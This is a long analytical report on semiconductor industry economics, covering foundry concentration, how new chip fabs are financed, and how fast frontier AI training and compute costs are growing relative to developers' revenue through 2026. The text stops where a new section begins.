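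A year later, Intel's sales were up by 25% and it committed to mass production of 14A in 2028, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*. It was still losing money, and after struggling to find customers, it now had too few factories. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

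On November 18, 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, without naming it. The customer will use an improved version called 18A-P, according to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026). *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Microsoft has expanded a separate deal to use Intel's packaging technology. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) reports that all eight companies in its title are evaluating 14A.

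These signs are encouraging for Intel, but they fall well short of the major 14A customer it said it needed. A company can evaluate a process without ordering a wafer, and nobody outside the deal knows how many 18A-P chips the new customer will buy. Intel's commitment to 14A probably owes more to demand for its own chips and to new outside investment than to these signs. If that demand fades before 2028, Intel could face the same decision again after spending even more money.

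### Rivalry or market power?

Economists and campaigners disagree about whether having so few chipmakers is a problem. ICLE's white paper, by Brian Albrecht, Geoffrey Manne, David Teece and Mario Zúñiga, argues that chipmakers compete *for* the market instead of within it. On this view, each node is a new race, and the winner's high profits are a temporary reward for a risky investment, most of which goes into the next race. Market share therefore shows who won the last race but is a poor measure of current competition.

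The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, published the report by Achilles and colleagues. They write that consolidation "is the result of business practices, not economies of scale". They blame patent abuse, exclusive deals and weak enforcement of competition law, and want the US government to help create four independent leading-edge foundries.

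ICLE has received money from Intel, Amazon, Google and Facebook, according to a disclosure page on Truth on the Market, a blog some ICLE staff write for. The paper defends the conduct of several chipmakers, including Intel, and the other three companies design chips and buy them in huge numbers. This funding is a good reason to check ICLE's claims, but it doesn't make them wrong.

ICLE emphasises the risk that TSMC took on Apple in the early 2010s, when it borrowed $7 billion and invested $9 billion to make half of Apple's processors. Apple split its orders between TSMC and Samsung for a while, found that very hard to manage, and then gave them all to TSMC. Achilles and colleagues emphasise that Apple later got special prices and bought TSMC's entire output of 3 nm chips for 2023, leaving none for competitors. However, they also report that Apple bought the chips after Intel had cancelled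 its own 3 nm orders, which weakens the claim that Apple shut others out, at least in that year.

Achilles and colleagues also point out that nine of the ten largest American chip companies paid $239 billion to shareholders over five years. They argue that these companies would have spent the money on fabs if scale mattered. But several of them are fabless and have no manufacturing experience. The Chinese failures suggest that they could easily have lost the money, and a company that knows this has a good reason to pay a foundry instead.

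Achilles and colleagues have stronger evidence on concentration. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's market share, was 3,621 for foundries in 2023. TSMC's 58% share contributed 3,364 of that. American regulators regard a market as highly concentrated if its index is over 1,800. The paper also estimates that TSMC earned more than 80% of the foundry industry's profits.

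ICLE replies that customers do switch chipmakers. Qualcomm, for example, moved its best phone chip to Samsung at 5 nm and was back at TSMC by 2022. ICLE's example of Huawei moving from TSMC to SMIC is less convincing, since American sanctions soon cut Huawei off from TSMC anyway.

TSMC has led at 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm, and its gross margin has risen sharply since 2019. If its high profits were only a temporary reward, rivals should have started to compete them away by now. The AI boom explains some of the higher margin, because customers want more chips than TSMC can make. But TSMC's position also seems more secure than ICLE allows. C. C. Wei claims that switching foundries takes about five years, and a new node arrives every two or three years, so a customer that decides to leave will probably depend on TSMC for at least one more node.

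The two explanations are compatible. High costs and technical failures left very few firms at the leading edge, and the difficulty of switching foundries now protects the largest of them. Breaking up exclusive deals might help Samsung and Intel find customers, but it wouldn't make fabs cheaper. Four independent foundries seem unlikely to survive for long without subsidies or a much larger market.

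### Did progress slow down?

New nodes kept arriving at about the same pace even as companies dropped out. By the table above, the industry took 13 years to go through the six steps from 130 nm to 14 nm, or 2.2 years each. The five steps from 14 nm to 2 nm, counting TSMC's short-lived 10 nm node of 2017, took 11 years, again 2.2 years each. The gap has recently been longer, with three years between 3 nm and 2 nm, and TSMC plans another three between 2 nm and A14.

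Each new node now brings a much smaller improvement than it used to. By TSMC's figures, density will increase only about 1.8-fold over the three steps from 5 nm in 2020 to A14 in 2028. Doubling every two years would have increased it 16-fold.

Physical limits are a simpler explanation than lack of competition for at least part of the slowdown in density gains, especially for SRAM, whose cells have almost stopped shrinking at every company. Lack of competition is probably not the main reason, because density was still close to doubling at each node while the number of companies fell from 25 to four. Intel was also under competitive pressure during its delay at 10 nm, with TSMC and Samsung close behind.

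Processor speeds show the same thing. Thompson and Spanuth date the turning point to 2004 or 2005, when smaller transistors stopped bringing the old gains in speed without using more power. General-purpose processors went from improving by 48% a year at their peak to just 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. At 48% a year, performance rises fiftyfold in a decade, while at 8% it only doubles. There were still perhaps five to ten leading-edge chipmakers at the time. (Intel had little competition in processors for personal computers, though, so weak rivalry may have made that particular slowdown worse.)

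Having fewer chipmakers could still slow progress. A chipmaker with no close rival can delay an expensive node without losing many customers. If Intel had dropped 14A, for example, TSMC would have had less reason to keep to its schedule. For now, both companies plan to start mass production of their next nodes in 2028.

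## How the remaining chipmakers finance new fabs

Chipmakers still pay for most leading-edge fabs with revenue from selling chips. Foundries can do this because they fill each fab with orders from many companies, few of which could fill one alone. Customers, outside investors and governments also contribute, and the terms of each arrangement determine who loses money if demand falls short. AI has increased how much chipmakers can spend, but they still bear most of the risk.

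### How a foundry pools its customers' orders

A chip designer that needs 40,000 wafers a year would use less than a tenth of a fab that can start 420,000. If it built a $20 billion fab just for itself, depreciation alone would cost about $77,500 a wafer. If it bought from a foundry at the hypothetical price of $15,000 a wafer, it would pay $600 million a year and nothing up front, or $300 million if its chip sold badly and it halved its order. The foundry turns the designer's fixed cost into a price per wafer, and the foundry's shareholders bear the loss on any capacity that no other customer wants.

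Pooling also keeps the machines busier. Suppose ten designers each have an even chance of a hit, which needs 60,000 wafers a year, or a flop, which needs 20,000. If each owned a fab just big enough for a hit, the fabs would be two-thirds full on average. If all ten shared a foundry's fab with room for 420,000 wafers a year, the hits and flops would largely cancel out, and the fab would be 91% full on average.

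This works much less well if the customers succeed and fail together. TSMC now gets about two-thirds of its revenue from high-performance computing, so suppose seven of the ten designers sell AI chips and have their hits and flops at the same time. The fab's average use then drops to 81%. In an AI slump it would be only 62% full, well below the 74% it needed to break even in the earlier example.

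| Arrangement | Average use of capacity | Depreciation per wafer sold |
|---|---|---|
| Each designer owns a small fab | 67% | $11,100 |
| Ten unrelated customers share a foundry | 91% | $8,100 |
| The same foundry, with seven of the ten in AI | 81% | $9,100 |

The first row understates the cost of small fabs, because it is based on the assumption that a fab a seventh of the size costs a seventh as much.

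A new foundry has no customers whose orders it can pool, so investors have to pay for its first fab. When TSMC started in 1987, Taiwan's government put up about 48% of the capital and the Dutch company Philips about 28%. Private Taiwanese investors supplied the rest.

### Apple's orders from TSMC

One big customer can persuade a foundry to build a fab that the foundry would otherwise consider too risky. Apple did this with TSMC in talks that began in 2010. Apple offered orders rather than capital, so TSMC had to raise the $9 billion for the project itself, and it borrowed most of the money. According to Jeff Williams, then a senior Apple executive, 6,000 people worked around the clock to get the fab in Tainan running in 11 months.

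The $9 billion was about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2010. If Apple had withdrawn, TSMC would have had to repay the loans and find other customers for the fab. Under the write-off rules used earlier, depreciation would have been about $1.4 billion a year, more than a quarter of TSMC's 2010 profit of roughly $5 billion. This would have hurt TSMC, but the company would have survived. TSMC also limited its risk by agreeing to make only half of Apple's processors.

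TSMC began shipping processors to Apple in 2014, and by the early 2020s Apple accounted for about a quarter of TSMC's revenue.

### Tesla's order from Samsung

Samsung had already started its fab in Taylor, Texas, when Tesla agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips by the end of 2033. The order gave Samsung a reason to finish the fab, but it comes to only about $2 billion a year. At $15,000 a wafer, that would use about a third of the capacity of a fab that can start 420,000 wafers a year.

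Tesla's $16.5 billion in orders also wouldn't pay for the fab. If a third of that goes on labour, power and materials, as in the earlier example, Samsung keeps $11 billion over eight years, and it has committed at least $17 billion to the project. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the $16.5 billion a bare minimum, so the real orders may be much larger.

Samsung and the public bear most of the loss if they aren't. The federal government awarded Samsung about $4.7 billion for its Texas investment, and Texas added a $250 million grant (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung Austin Semiconductor*, 2025). What Tesla would owe if it cancelled depends on contract terms that neither company has published.

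### The chipmakers' investment in ASML

In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to help pay for research at their supplier ASML, which was developing EUV scanners and machines for 450 mm wafers and didn't want to carry the whole cost for so few buyers. The three chipmakers promised €1.38 billion over five years, or about €276 million a year, nearly half of ASML's research spending at the time. Intel promised 60% of the money.

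The chipmakers also paid about €3.85 billion for 23% of ASML's shares, with restricted voting rights. ASML returned that money to its other shareholders, so it didn't fund any research. But the shares entitled the chipmakers to part of the profits if the machines succeeded.

The research money was at risk regardless of chip demand. Intel had earmarked €553 million of its contribution for 450 mm technology, which ASML put on hold the following year. EUV succeeded, but any chipmaker could then buy the scanners, including those that had paid nothing towards the research. Companies will accept that kind of free-riding only if they need the machine badly enough. It also helps if there are very few of them, since three buyers could agree on how to split the bill far more easily than 25 could have.

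### Research alliances

Chipmakers have also shared the cost of developing manufacturing processes. In the 2000s, IBM led an alliance in New York state that included Samsung, AMD, Toshiba, Infineon and STMicroelectronics. Each member contributed money or engineers and could use the resulting process in its own fabs.

If a company splits its research costs equally with two partners, the annual revenue it needs to keep building $20 billion fabs falls from the $25 billion estimated earlier to about $17 billion. But each partner still has to pay for its own fab and find enough orders to fill it, and the alliance doesn't compensate any of them if demand falls short.

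Samsung is the only one of those six companies that still makes leading-edge processors, although the others might have stopped sooner without the alliance. GlobalFoundries, which inherited AMD's place in it, later gave up on its own 14 nm process and licensed Samsung's. A licence saves a company from repeating the research but leaves it dependent on a competitor for the next node.

Public money has supported such alliances too. Fourteen American chipmakers formed Sematech in 1987, and the US Defense Department paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Sematech later focused on helping American toolmakers. Today Rapidus bases its 2 nm process on technology from IBM, which has no leading-edge fabs of its own.

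### Investors who buy into a single fab

An investor can finance specific fabs without buying shares in the chipmaker. In 2022 the Canadian investment firm Brookfield agreed to pay 49% of the cost of Intel's new fabs in Arizona, up to $15 billion of a $30 billion project. In 2024 the American firm Apollo paid $11 billion for 49% of a joint venture tied to Intel's Fab 34 in Ireland. Intel kept control of the factories in both deals.

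Intel raised a lot of cash this way but kept most of the risk. It buys wafers from the joint ventures at cost plus a margin and must take a minimum quantity or pay penalties. The investors receive a fairly steady income, much like lenders.

The half-empty 2 nm fab from the earlier example shows how dangerous this can be. The $32 billion fab brings in $7.6 billion of cash a year when full. Suppose an outside investor pays for 49% of it and the chipmaker guarantees that investor 49% of the full-capacity cash, or $3.7 billion a year. If orders fall by half, the fab brings in only $3.8 billion. The investor still gets $3.7 billion, and the chipmaker is left with about $0.1 billion.

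Such deals suit a company that is short of cash but confident of its orders. Intel was certainly short of cash.

### American subsidies and the stake in Intel

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories. TSMC was awarded $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. The grants equalled about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona. If a subsidised fab fails for lack of demand, the government and the chipmaker each lose what they put in.

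Tax credits are worth more than the grants. The act gave chipmakers back 25% of what they spent on qualifying plants, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. A $20 billion fab could earn a credit of up to $7 billion. The chipmaker receives it once the fab is in use, even if orders later fall. Under the law as of 2025, a fab qualifies only if construction begins by the end of 2026.

In August 2025, a month after Intel's warning about 14A, the government took almost 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. So Intel got little money that it hadn't already been promised. The main change was that taxpayers now got shares in return, whose value would depend on whether Intel recovered.

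The $8.9 billion would have covered only about four and a half months of Intel's 2024 capital spending. SoftBank and Nvidia together invested another $7 billion over the following months.

### Japan and China

Japan's government is paying a much larger share of Rapidus's costs. By late 2025 the government had planned about ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) of support through the 2027 financial year, out of roughly ¥5 trillion that the company expected to need before volume production. Rapidus's eight founding shareholders, including Toyota and Sony, started it with ¥7.3 billion. If Rapidus fails to find customers, Japanese taxpayers will bear most of the loss.

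China's main chip fund raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds between 2014 and 2024. It invests across the industry, including in toolmakers and chip designers. In 2020 it put $1.5 billion into SMIC's subsidiary for 14 nm and finer chips, and a Shanghai state fund added $750 million. SMIC's own share of the subsidiary fell from 50% to 38.5%.

State owners can accept losses that private investors wouldn't, because they want a domestic supply of chips as well as a profit. This keeps a chipmaker in business longer, but also makes it easier to keep funding a bad project.

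### How much of the leading edge is private?

Private capital still pays for most leading-edge production. TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). The company's CHIPS grant is about a tenth of what it plans to spend in 2026, and its operations bring in more cash than it invests. The $39 billion Congress set aside for the entire industry would cover TSMC's spending for less than eight months.

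Among the companies trying to catch up, however, Rapidus and SMIC depend heavily on the state, and Intel has needed money from both its government and outside investors. TSMC also began as a government project, so public money has been more important for entering the business than for staying in it. Without public money, there would probably be fewer challengers, but the leading edge would still advance.

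### TSMC's Arizona expansion

TSMC's plans in Arizona have grown far beyond what American subsidies can explain. In July 2026 it promised another $100 billion for at least four more fabs and for advanced packaging plants (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*), which brought its American commitment to $265 billion. By comparison, it spent about $101 billion worldwide in the three years to 2025.

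TSMC can slow its pledged investment if orders weaken, but 张 reports that the company has already finished constructing its second Arizona fab and is installing the machines. TSMC now expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned.

C. C. Wei says most of TSMC's large American customers have asked for more capacity. US administrations have also used subsidies and the threat of tariffs to press TSMC to build in the country, so the size of the pledge doesn't reflect demand alone.

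TSMC pays for the expansion partly through lower profits. It expects new overseas fabs to take nearly two percentage points off its gross margin in 2026 and three to four points in the next few years. Three to four points of its expected 2026 revenue of $176 billion would be $5 billion to $7 billion a year, which a foundry with much thinner margins couldn't afford.

### Terafab, a new entrant

Elon Musk wants his companies to build their own leading-edge fab instead of relying on a foundry. The project, called Terafab, would make and package processors and memory at one site in Grimes County, Texas. Its chips would go into Tesla's cars and robots and into computers that SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, wants to put in orbit.

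Cost estimates for Terafab have varied widely. Musk announced a $25 billion project in March 2026, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). Two months later, a public notice estimated the cost at $55 billion or more, rising to $119 billion with later phases, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant (1)* (2026). In August, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion. It is unclear how that phase relates to the $55 billion.

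The first phase would cost less than one ordinary leading-edge fab. The full $119 billion would buy about six fabs at $20 billion each, or nearly four at $32 billion, with nothing left for memory or packaging. Either would be tiny compared with the stated goal of producing a terawatt of computing hardware every year. SpaceX expects to have about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026, so the goal is to make more than 300 times that much each year.

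Government support for the first phase is modest so far. Texas is contributing a $30 million grant, less than 0.2% of the cost, and local school districts have agreed to tax incentives. The county commissioners voted four to one for a tax reduction, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. The federal tax credit could be worth far more, up to $5.9 billion if the whole phase qualified. Construction is due to begin in 2026, according to state records cited by Manufacturing Dive, which would be just in time to qualify for the credit.

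SpaceX would bear most of the loss if Terafab failed. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing in May described only a "general framework" with Tesla, and Electrek notes that the companies hadn't agreed on how much to spend. Neither Tesla nor Intel, which had joined in April, was obliged to stay.

SpaceX has enough revenue, in theory, to pay for a $55 billion plant over three years. A company that spends 35% of its revenue on capital projects would need revenue of about $52 billion a year to do that. SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $58 billion a year at that rate, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

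But SpaceX is spending far more than that on other things. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, a third more than its revenue. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $8.8 billion, so investors or lenders had to cover a gap of about $11 billion. It expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the next quarter, and it plans to add 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027 alone. A serious fab would have to compete with data centres for the same money.

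Tesla has more than $45 billion in cash and investments, but it isn't spending heavily on Terafab yet. *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company reduced its planned capital spending for 2026 from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. Tesla's finance chief expects spending to rise in the next few years, partly to build a chip factory.

### Musk's schedule and the talks with TSMC

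Musk gave Terafab's latest schedule on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call. He expects to start installing equipment in the first half of 2027, make a test chip around May or June, and produce "some kind of useful chip" in volume in the third quarter of 2028. He was describing a plant in Austin, so the dates may not apply to the larger site in Grimes County.

That schedule looks very optimistic. Even TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new node to full production. Terafab could save time by using a process from Intel or by starting with an older node, which can still make useful chips. A working test chip would be real progress, but Intel's trouble at 10 nm shows that a company can have one and still be far from making millions of chips with few faults.

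Musk also wants to change the machines. He says that existing fabs don't use custom equipment, and that Terafab will start with standard machines, modify them to work faster, and build its own where there are bottlenecks (박, 2026, *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*). Tesla has experience of this in car factories. In a fab, though, a small change to one machine can ruin wafers several steps later, which is one reason chipmakers are usually cautious.

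On October 15, 2026, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. He was open to different forms of ownership but insisted that TSMC run any such plant. Musk had already written that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it.

A deal between TSMC and Terafab would make financial sense for both. TSMC can't meet demand, and the deal would let it expand with less of its own money at risk. Terafab would gain a tenant with hundreds of customers. Without that tenant, it would depend on two companies run by the same person and lose most of the benefit of pooling demand across many customers.

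Control is the obstacle. 박 reports that people in the industry worry that Musk's companies might learn a chipmaker's methods and later compete with it, although Wei did not give this as his reason. If TSMC does run part of the site, Terafab will add leading-edge capacity without adding a competitor.

### Has AI raised the ceiling or moved the risk?

AI demand has increased how much TSMC can spend on new fabs. The company expects to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, and it can pay for this from current sales. Because TSMC mostly doesn't need its customers' money to build, AI demand has done more than shift the financial risk to them.

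Customers are also taking on some of the risk. By October 2025, Nvidia had committed to buy about $50 billion of chips, memory and other parts from its suppliers, even if its own sales fell. Musk's companies would go further by paying for a fab themselves. A foundry can safely build more capacity when its customers make commitments like these than when it relies on forecasts.

But TSMC still owns its fabs and bears their depreciation. It would also most need its customers to keep their promises to buy chips if AI revenue collapsed. Many of them would then be short of money at the same time, and TSMC would have trouble holding them all to their contracts.

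## What frontier AI training costs and how long private capital can pay for it

The costs of frontier AI double every six to thirteen months, depending on which costs one counts, while the cost of a chip factory takes years to double. So far, revenue and investment have kept up. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already spends more on computing than it earns. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would start to do so sometime between mid-2027 and late 2028 if revenue growth slowed and spending growth didn't.

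### Four costs that are easy to confuse

To train a model, a company runs huge amounts of data through it on thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters along the way. Cost estimates for the same model can differ twentyfold because they include different expenses.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million. This is an amortised cost, which counts electricity and only the share of the hardware's life that the run used up. Experiments and failed attempts bring the hardware cost to $90 million, and researchers' pay takes the total above $100 million. All the chips, servers and networking equipment used for the run cost about $800 million to buy.

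A company's total annual computing bill is larger still, because it also covers answering customers' requests. *The finances of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year.

| Cost | GPT-4 | A more recent figure | Nearest equivalent in chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run | $40 million | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Last stage of developing a node |
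| All research, including failed runs | Over $100 million | $5 billion (OpenAI in 2024, computing only) | All research for a node |
| The computing cluster | $800 million | $35 billion | A fab |
| A company's yearly computing bill | – | $40 billion (Anthropic, late 2026) | A year of research, depreciation and running costs |

The cluster is most like a fab. Someone has to pay for it before it earns anything, and its machines lose value quickly whether or not they are in use. A training run is more like process development, since it costs the same however many customers the model has.

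But AI developers mostly rent their clusters from cloud companies, and a cluster is much easier to hand over to another company than a fab is, because a customer's chip designs have to suit the fab's process. In 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

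The final training run is usually a small part of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which $500 million, or about 10%, went to the final runs of models it released. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

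Cottier and colleagues assumed a much smaller gap, putting the total computing for a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They counted work towards one particular model, while Denain and Wu include research that never led to a release. The broader figure is more useful for judging what a company can afford.

### How Cottier and colleagues priced a training run

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released through 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. They worked out what the hardware cost to buy and how much of its value each training run used up.

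They assumed that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, because newer chips offer more computing for the same money. Suppose a cluster is worth $500 million when a three-month run begins. It loses about 8% of its value in that time, so the run costs $40 million plus electricity. The developer still has a cluster worth $460 million, which it can use to train the next model or serve customers.

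On average, 44% of the amortised cost went on AI chips, 29% on the rest of the servers, 17% on the network connecting them and 9% on energy. For four models, the paper also estimated the cost of the whole development process. Pay for research staff, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of that total, and energy made up 2% to 6%.

The cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation using cloud rental prices for chips. The costs were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The estimate of the growth rate is therefore more reliable than the estimated cost of any single run.

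The trend in training costs, extended from GPT-4's $40 million, reaches $1 billion around the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations could then afford to train frontier models.

### Has anyone spent a billion dollars on one run?

A billion-dollar training run has probably happened by now, but public estimates don't show one. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's data to chart the cost of the most expensive known run over time. By July 2026 the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The trend from Cottier and colleagues would have put it at about $740 million.

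This shortfall may only reflect secrecy about later, more expensive runs. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If that is also the most expensive known run, the tenfold rise took 28 months, a rate of 2.7-fold a year, which is faster than the trend.

OpenAI's budget suggests the same. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Suppose half of that goes on research, and a tenth of the research spending goes on final training runs, as in 2024. OpenAI would then spend $2.5 billion on final runs this year, and it could easily have spent $1 billion of that on one model.

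In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a single training run would cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within two more years. The first forecast was too early, at least at OpenAI, where all the final training runs of 2024 together cost about half that much.

### The price of the largest clusters

AI clusters are easier to track than training runs because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025. Among those that ranked in the top ten when they opened, hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year.

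Their computing power grew faster than their hardware cost, at 2.5-fold a year. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones. Dividing the growth in cost by the growth in computing power shows that the hardware for a given amount of computing got about 24% cheaper each year. Similarly, the cost per transistor fell even as fabs became more expensive.

The largest cluster in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of 0.3 gigawatts. (The size of AI data centres is usually measured in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The largest that Epoch AI now lists is a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost $35 billion.

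The second price includes buildings, so the two aren't quite comparable. If hardware was two-thirds of the total, New Carlisle's hardware cost about $23 billion, which the trend doesn't reach until early 2027. Clusters have therefore stayed on the trend or slightly ahead of it. In March 2025 the largest cluster cost about a third as much as a $20 billion fab. The largest now costs more than the $32 billion projected for a 2 nm fab.

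If the trend continues, the leading cluster of 2030 will contain two million chips, with hardware worth $200 billion, and need nine gigawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues had data on only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, but they probably missed few of the largest clusters, because those attract so much attention. The private sector's share of the computing power in their data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

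### AI costs beside Rock's law

At 2.4-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run doubles in about 9.5 months. It rises 33-fold in four years, the time a chip factory's cost takes to double under Rock's law.

| Cost | Growth each year | Time to double | Rise in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fab since 1995 | 1.08–1.10-fold | 7.5–9 years | 1.4-fold |
| A fab under Rock's law | 1.19-fold | 4 years | 2-fold |
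| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 8-fold |
| Hardware for the largest AI clusters | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 13-fold |
| One frontier training run, to 2023 | 2.4-fold | 9.5 months | 33-fold |
| OpenAI's yearly computing bill | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 81-fold |
| Anthropic's yearly computing bill | 4-fold | 6 months | 256-fold |

Even at their fastest, fab costs took 2.4 years to double. AI developers' spending could grow much faster because they started small and bought a rising share of an existing supply of chips. Anthropic's computing cost only $433 million in 2023. Another 256-fold rise from $40 billion would bring spending to about $10 trillion a year, a twelfth of today's world output, so the growth rate in the last row of the table can't continue for the next four years unless AI transforms the economy first.

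### The revenue needed for a cluster

The minimum-revenue formula for fabs, R = C ÷ (k × T), also works for clusters. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, C, at $38 billion. Anthropic spent about 60% of its third-quarter revenue on computing, so k can be 0.6. With new clusters growing so fast, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier might have to pay for one in two years, which makes T equal to 2. It then needs revenue of

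$38 billion ÷ (0.6 × 2) ≈ $32 billion a year

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Both companies are above the threshold, but neither is close to the $167 billion a year that the same formula gives for the $200 billion cluster of 2030.

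Like the figure for a single fab, $32 billion is a minimum. The 60% has to pay for all of a developer's computing, and both companies need several gigawatts to train new models and serve their customers.

Renting greatly reduces the revenue a developer needs. Suppose a cloud company borrows the $38 billion at 6%, recovers it over five years, and spends $0.9 billion a year running the data centre. It would have to charge at least $9.9 billion a year in rent. A developer that spends 60% of its revenue on computing could pay this with revenue of $17 billion a year, about half of what it would need to buy the data centre over two years.

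The cloud companies are far richer than the developers. Amazon planned capital spending of $200 billion for 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges*. When a company's budget is known, as here, it replaces k × R. At that rate, if Amazon spent nothing on warehouses, it could in two years build ten one-gigawatt data centres or pay for the $200 billion cluster twice.

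Alphabet, Google's parent, expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital investment, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). That is about 45% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion, a capital intensity within TSMC's usual range. Its cloud business brought in only $20 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate of $80 billion, so advertising is paying for much of the construction, just as memory profits help Samsung pay for its foundry.

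Even these companies are nearing the limit of what they can fund themselves. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC spent less than half of its operating cash on capital projects in that quarter, so it has much more room to keep building than the companies whose demand fills its fabs.

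### When computing costs would outrun revenue

Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its costs. In 2025 it was on course to spend about $9.7 billion in total and take in $4.5 billion in revenue, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

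The three scenarios below start from Anthropic's position in the third quarter of 2026, with revenue of $68 billion a year and computing costs of $40 billion a year. Computing costs triple every year in all three, which is OpenAI's recent pace and slower than Anthropic's, and only revenue growth differs. Each cell gives revenue, then computing costs, in billions of dollars a year.

| Revenue growth | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Late 2029 | Computing overtakes revenue |
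|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 204 / 120 | 612 / 360 | 1,836 / 1,080 | Never |
| Triples, then doubles, then grows by half | 204 / 120 | 408 / 360 | 612 / 1,080 | Around October 2028 |
| Grows by half every year from now | 102 / 120 | 153 / 360 | 230 / 1,080 | Around May 2027 |

In the middle scenario, revenue triples, then doubles, then grows by half, as You and Bye would expect in a maturing industry. The date when costs overtake revenue is also sensitive to spending, and would fall around the end of 2027 if the computing bill quadrupled every year instead.

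In the first scenario, revenue keeps up with spending, but the size of the economy soon becomes a limit. By late 2029 one company would be spending over $1 trillion a year on computing, more than the whole world now invests in AI chips and data centres. Revenue can support that only if AI has by then taken over a large part of the work people do.

In practice, a developer would cut its plans before costs got as far ahead of revenue as the last column of figures implies. The scenarios show when tripling would have to stop, but that date isn't a hard limit, because developers can spend more than they earn. OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 is larger than its revenue, which was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Forkast. Investors cover the shortfall because they expect revenue to catch up. (OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud companies, while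 Anthropic counts the full price, so the gap between their reported revenues is somewhat smaller than it looks.)

### How borrowed money postpones the limit

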